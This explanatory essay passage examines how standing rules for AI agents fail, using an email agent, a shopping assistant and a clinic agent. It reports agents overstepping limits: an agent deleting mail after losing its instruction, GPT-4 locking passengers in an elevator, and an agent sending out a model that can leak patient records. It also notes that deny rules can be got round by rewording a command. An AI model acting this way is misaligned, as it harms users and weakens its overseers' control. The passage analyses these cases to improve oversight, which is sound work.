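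The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue called relying on that a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed (2026) also reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the 3/n rule would not have helped, however many messages the agent had handled correctly. Testing the instruction on a full-sized copy of the real data would have been better.

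Afterwards the agent stored the requirement in its memory as a "hard rule", but that rule is still only text for the model to read. According to Claude Code's documentation, the program enforces permission rules, while written instructions only influence what the model tries to do. A permission rule requiring Yue's approval would have held back each deletion even if the model had lost the instruction. Because Yue wanted only suggestions at first, letting the agent read mail but not delete it would have worked even better, without hundreds of approval prompts.

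Enforced rules can also fail. Anthropic warns that a rule denying a command matches the command's text, so it can miss the same action written another way. Limiting what the agent can reach is more reliable. Ana could give her assistant a prepaid card with $100 on it, which would cap her losses even if the assistant misread or ignored her instruction.

Instructions that software can't enforce, such as "choose the brand I'd like", have to stay in the text that the model reads. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommends that agent programs reload a user's rules from their original source after every summary and keep permission settings where the model can't change them. Joshi tested both in a single self-built program, and tested the reloading only with scripted replies instead of a real model. Reloading ensures that the model receives the rules again, but not that it follows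 them.

When Ana finds a bad purchase in her log, she should compare it with the rule as written before changing anything. If the rule permitted the purchase, she needs a better rule. If the rule clearly forbade it, she should leave the wording alone and check whether the model received the rule and whether any software enforced it. If the rule could be read either way, as when the assistant buys from a new seller on a marketplace she has used for years, she should clarify the rule and add the case to her precedents. If she counted all three kinds of purchase as ones the rule wrongly allowed, the rule would look worse than it is, and she might keep adding exceptions to a rule that the assistant never applied.

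## Standing instructions for actions the principal cannot judge

Ana could improve her shopping rule because she understood every purchase she judged. Now suppose the manager of a medical clinic uses AI agents to look after its computer systems. She tells them, "Never send patient records outside the clinic." One agent has trained a statistical model on the records to predict missed appointments, and is about to send it to an outside company that will run it. No record would leave the clinic, but an expert can sometimes reconstruct parts of the records from such a model. The manager didn't know this when she gave the rule, and she couldn't judge the risk by inspecting the file.

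### Rules in place of consultation

People write rules for agents partly so that the agents don't have to consult them about every action. AI developers likewise can't decide what their models should do in each conversation, so they write general instructions in advance. Anthropic does this for its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI does it in the Model Spec.

The table sets out the argument for expecting such rules to fail when nobody can judge the results.

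| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People use rules as a substitute for consultation | Direct. Agents' permission settings and the developers' documents both work this way |
| Rules conflict with their authors' verdicts even in familiar cases | Direct. People's own rules for phones, food donations and location sharing conflicted with 15% to 41% of their verdicts, though noise explains part of this |
| The conflict is probably larger in unfamiliar cases | Extrapolation from everyday tasks |
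| The principal can no longer find the conflict by judging a sample | True by definition if the principal can't tell good actions from bad ones, but only partly true if there are simply too many actions |

The extrapolation is plausible because people discover many exceptions only when they see cases, and someone who knows little about a field will probably foresee even fewer.

But the studies of everyday rules did not test this directly, and some rules may work well even when the person who wrote them doesn't understand the field. "Never delete the backups", for example, could suit almost every case. The manager may also have no opinion yet about sending out a statistical model. Her rule should then be compared with the verdict she would reach once she understood the risk, which is harder to measure than the verdicts in those studies.

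### What a sample can still show

If the agents take a million simple actions a day, the manager can still judge a random sample, which can reveal frequent mistakes but will probably miss a rare disaster. As in Ana's case, finding no errors in 300 actions would rule out an error rate above about 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 bad actions a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, she would have to judge about 3 million actions without finding an error, which would take roughly 25 working years at a minute each.

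Speed is less of a problem if she can undo an action after reviewing it. She can correct a wrong appointment time the next morning, but she can't take back a model that another company has already copied.

When actions are too hard for the manager to understand, her mistaken verdicts add noise and weaken the test. The table compares a perfect rule, which always gives the outcome she would choose if informed, with a flawed rule that does so 80% of the time. The last column gives the number of cases she would need for an 80% chance of detecting the flawed rule at the usual 5% significance level.

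| How often her verdicts match her informed ones | Perfect rule's agreement rate | Flawed rule's agreement rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 74% | About 40 |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | About 1,200 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The calculation assumes that her mistakes are random, but they may not be if she relies on the agents to explain their actions. An explanation that made a bad action sound necessary could mislead her, just as people in Wu's study often shared data they wrongly believed a tool needed. A rule permitting that action would then score well.

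She could ask a privacy expert to judge the sample for her. This would restore the check as long as the expert understood the actions and applied the manager's priorities. It would not help with actions that no available expert understood.

### Following the letter

An agent that follows the wording of the manager's rule will send the statistical model, because the model is not a patient record. Following the wording does have advantages. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that clear rules make an AI system more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to identify. Clear rules also don't require anyone to trust the system's good sense.

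The objection to standing instructions is that the agent repeats their author's oversights. If 50 clinics use the same rule, agents at all 50 may send out the clinics' models. A repeated mistake is easier to correct than 50 different ones, but only once someone has recognised it.

The effect of an instruction's wording may also be harder to predict than it looks. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 played an elevator robot bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Passengers had told the robot that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe.

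He and colleagues then measured how often language models disagree about what a rule requires. They adapted 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 and had five models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one requiring "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85%.

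These figures may overstate the ambiguity of Anthropic's rules. A model used the original rules to choose between two responses, for example by preferring the one that most supports freedom. He et al. turned them into requirements that every response had to meet on its own. A response about fixing a spreadsheet can't easily "support and encourage freedom", so some judges may have failed it while others treated the rule as irrelevant.

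Lawyers have long had methods for reading ambiguous rules, and the researchers tried 12 of them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. A narrow reading keeps to the text, for example, while a broad one considers its purpose. Telling all five models to use the same method usually made their judgments more consistent, though how much it helped depended on the rule and the method.

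Rewording the rules helped too. This time the researchers used a single model and told it to apply each of the 12 methods in turn, which simulated 12 different readers. They measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of readers who reach each verdict. For yes/no verdicts, entropy is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of 11 to 1 gives about 0.41. Software then reworded the five rules that divided these readers most. On 5,000 new conversations, the average entropy of the original rules was between 0.27 and 0.41, and that of the reworded rules was between 0.02 and 0.10.

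In one case, "must discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty became "must not promote or condone" it. The new wording is easier to apply because a response on an unrelated topic, such as spreadsheets, clearly complies. But it is also weaker, since it allows a response to describe torture neutrally. Seven people checked the rewordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the ones the researchers selected.

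The researchers acknowledge that consistent verdicts can still differ from what the rule's author intended. A narrow reading of the clinic's rule allows the agent to send the model, while a broad reading probably forbids it. If every agent adopted the narrow reading, they would all agree, but the patients' data would still be at risk.

### Predicting an informed decision

An agent could instead consider what the manager would decide if she knew about the risk. This could correct her omission without requiring her to foresee the risk. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 29, 2026 version, moves partly toward this approach. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

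Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning in the new Spec that models that follow instructions only literally fail in the cases people did not fully anticipate, where their abilities matter most. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own.

OpenAI therefore wants the model to help people reflect without deciding for them. Before sending an angry email, for instance, the model can mention that the user might regret it. It should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. At the clinic, the agent would tell the manager about the privacy risk and wait for her answer.

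This works well for one transfer, but it relies on the consultation that the rule was meant to replace. If the agents face thousands of such questions, they can't raise them all. An agent could choose a safer alternative, such as running the model on the clinic's own computers, but it would still have to predict whether the manager would accept the cost.

Such predictions require a model of the person's values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that the Spec now explains how a model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Most of that evidence will come from familiar situations. The clinic's agents might misjudge the manager's view of statistical models if they inferred it from how she handles paper files, just as Wu's predictor misjudged someone whose habits differed between areas of life.

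The predictions are also hard to check, because nobody can observe what an informed manager would have decided. As a partial test, the agents could record their predictions for 20 decisions, an expert could spend a day explaining those decisions to the manager, and she could then give her own verdicts. Even if the predictions matched her verdicts, they might still be wrong for actions she couldn't come to understand in a day.

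There may be no single informed decision to predict. The order in which philosophers saw the trolley cases influenced which principle they endorsed. The manager might similarly decide differently depending on whether the expert began with the patients harmed by past leaks or the appointments the model could save. An agent that chose the order could influence the decision it was trying to predict.

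OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not fully behave as the new Spec describes and said it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Firm prohibitions, with judgment elsewhere

Anthropic combines a small number of absolute rules with judgment about everything else. Askell and colleagues give three situations in which firm rules make the most sense: when errors would be so harmful that predictability becomes critical, when the system's judgment may not be robust enough, and when people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the system. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* calls the absolute rules "hard constraints" and reserves them for especially high-stakes behavior. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them forbids meaningful help with bioweapons attacks.

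Outside these limits, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. It also believes that training a model on unexplained rules can have side effects. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest, may come to care more about protecting itself than about helping. The constitution presents this as Anthropic's current understanding and doesn't report an experiment on this example.

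A hard constraint applies even if someone has convinced Claude that ethics requires breaking it. Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning. Anthropic expected that Claude might want an exception to these rules, just as someone who makes a rule against late-night shopping expects to want one. Such rules suit actions the principal can't judge, because the principal may be unable to refute a persuasive argument for an exception.

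OpenAI's Spec also contains firm limits, which Mowshowitz says the October update left unchanged. It ranks other instructions by authority, so users can override some principles but not others. A model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the action or taking an indirect route. Another rule, which users can't override, requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. The model therefore doesn't have to judge whether its surroundings are real, which it could get wrong.

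Choosing the prohibitions is the hard part. The table shows how three versions of the clinic's rule apply to three actions. Suppose the manager, with expert advice, would allow the referral letter and the monthly count but not the transfer of the statistical model.

| Prohibition | Referral letter quoting a record, with the patient's consent | Monthly count of appointments | Statistical model that could reveal records |
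|---|---|---|---|
| "Never send patient records outside the clinic" | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| "Never send out anything derived from patient records" | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| "Never let outsiders recover patient information without consent" | Allows | Allows | Depends on whether the agent recognises the risk |

The second version protects the data but stops work the clinic needs to do. The third describes the harm the manager wants to prevent, so it covers methods she has never heard of. But to follow it, an agent must correctly judge whether outsiders could recover the information. Adding the word "never" does not help if the manager distrusts that judgment.

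Prohibitions on particular actions are easier to enforce. The clinic could block every outgoing file except letters that a doctor has approved and reports in a fixed format. This rule would wrongly block many files, which may be acceptable to prevent a leak nobody could reverse. A similar rule would cause too many errors in most of the agents' other work, such as rearranging appointments, so the manager would still depend on their judgment there.

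### Stress-testing a developer's rules

Developers can't foresee every conflict in a specification by reading it. To find these conflicts, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write requests that forced a choice between two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. The researchers gave 12 models more than 300,000 varied requests and scored how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

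The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five answers failed or were ambiguous for 9.7% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they disagreed least.

Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of problems in the Spec. If five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies all the rules. In some cases, for example, one principle required the models to assume that users had good intentions, while another required them to avoid helping with possible harm. But all five models may have missed an acceptable answer because they shared a fault.

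The result also depends heavily on the judges. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time (kappa of 0.42 for all three). If one objection was enough to flag an answer, all five answers failed in 49.4% of the most divisive requests instead of 9.7%. Some judges missed violations, but the researchers attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of the Spec. One judge accepted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution because everything in it was accurate, while another thought the omission itself made it inaccurate.

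Even when every answer complied, some were more useful than others. When asked how to build self-defence tools, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the judges passed all five answers. Across the wider set of requests, Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. When a specification leaves a choice open, the answer may therefore depend on which company's model someone uses.

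The percentages don't measure how often these problems arise in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to create conflicts. The results also come from older models and a version of the Spec that OpenAI has since rewritten. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in philosophy and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Repeating the stress test on the new Spec would show how many of the conflicts remain.

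The test also provides little evidence about agents like the clinic's, since the models only wrote answers. The compliance tests that OpenAI published in March 2026 have the same limit because they cover only text conversations. OpenAI measures agents' behavior with separate internal tests. Neither set of tests compares a model's choice with what an informed principal would have decided, so a model could pass both and still send the clinic's data to the outside company.
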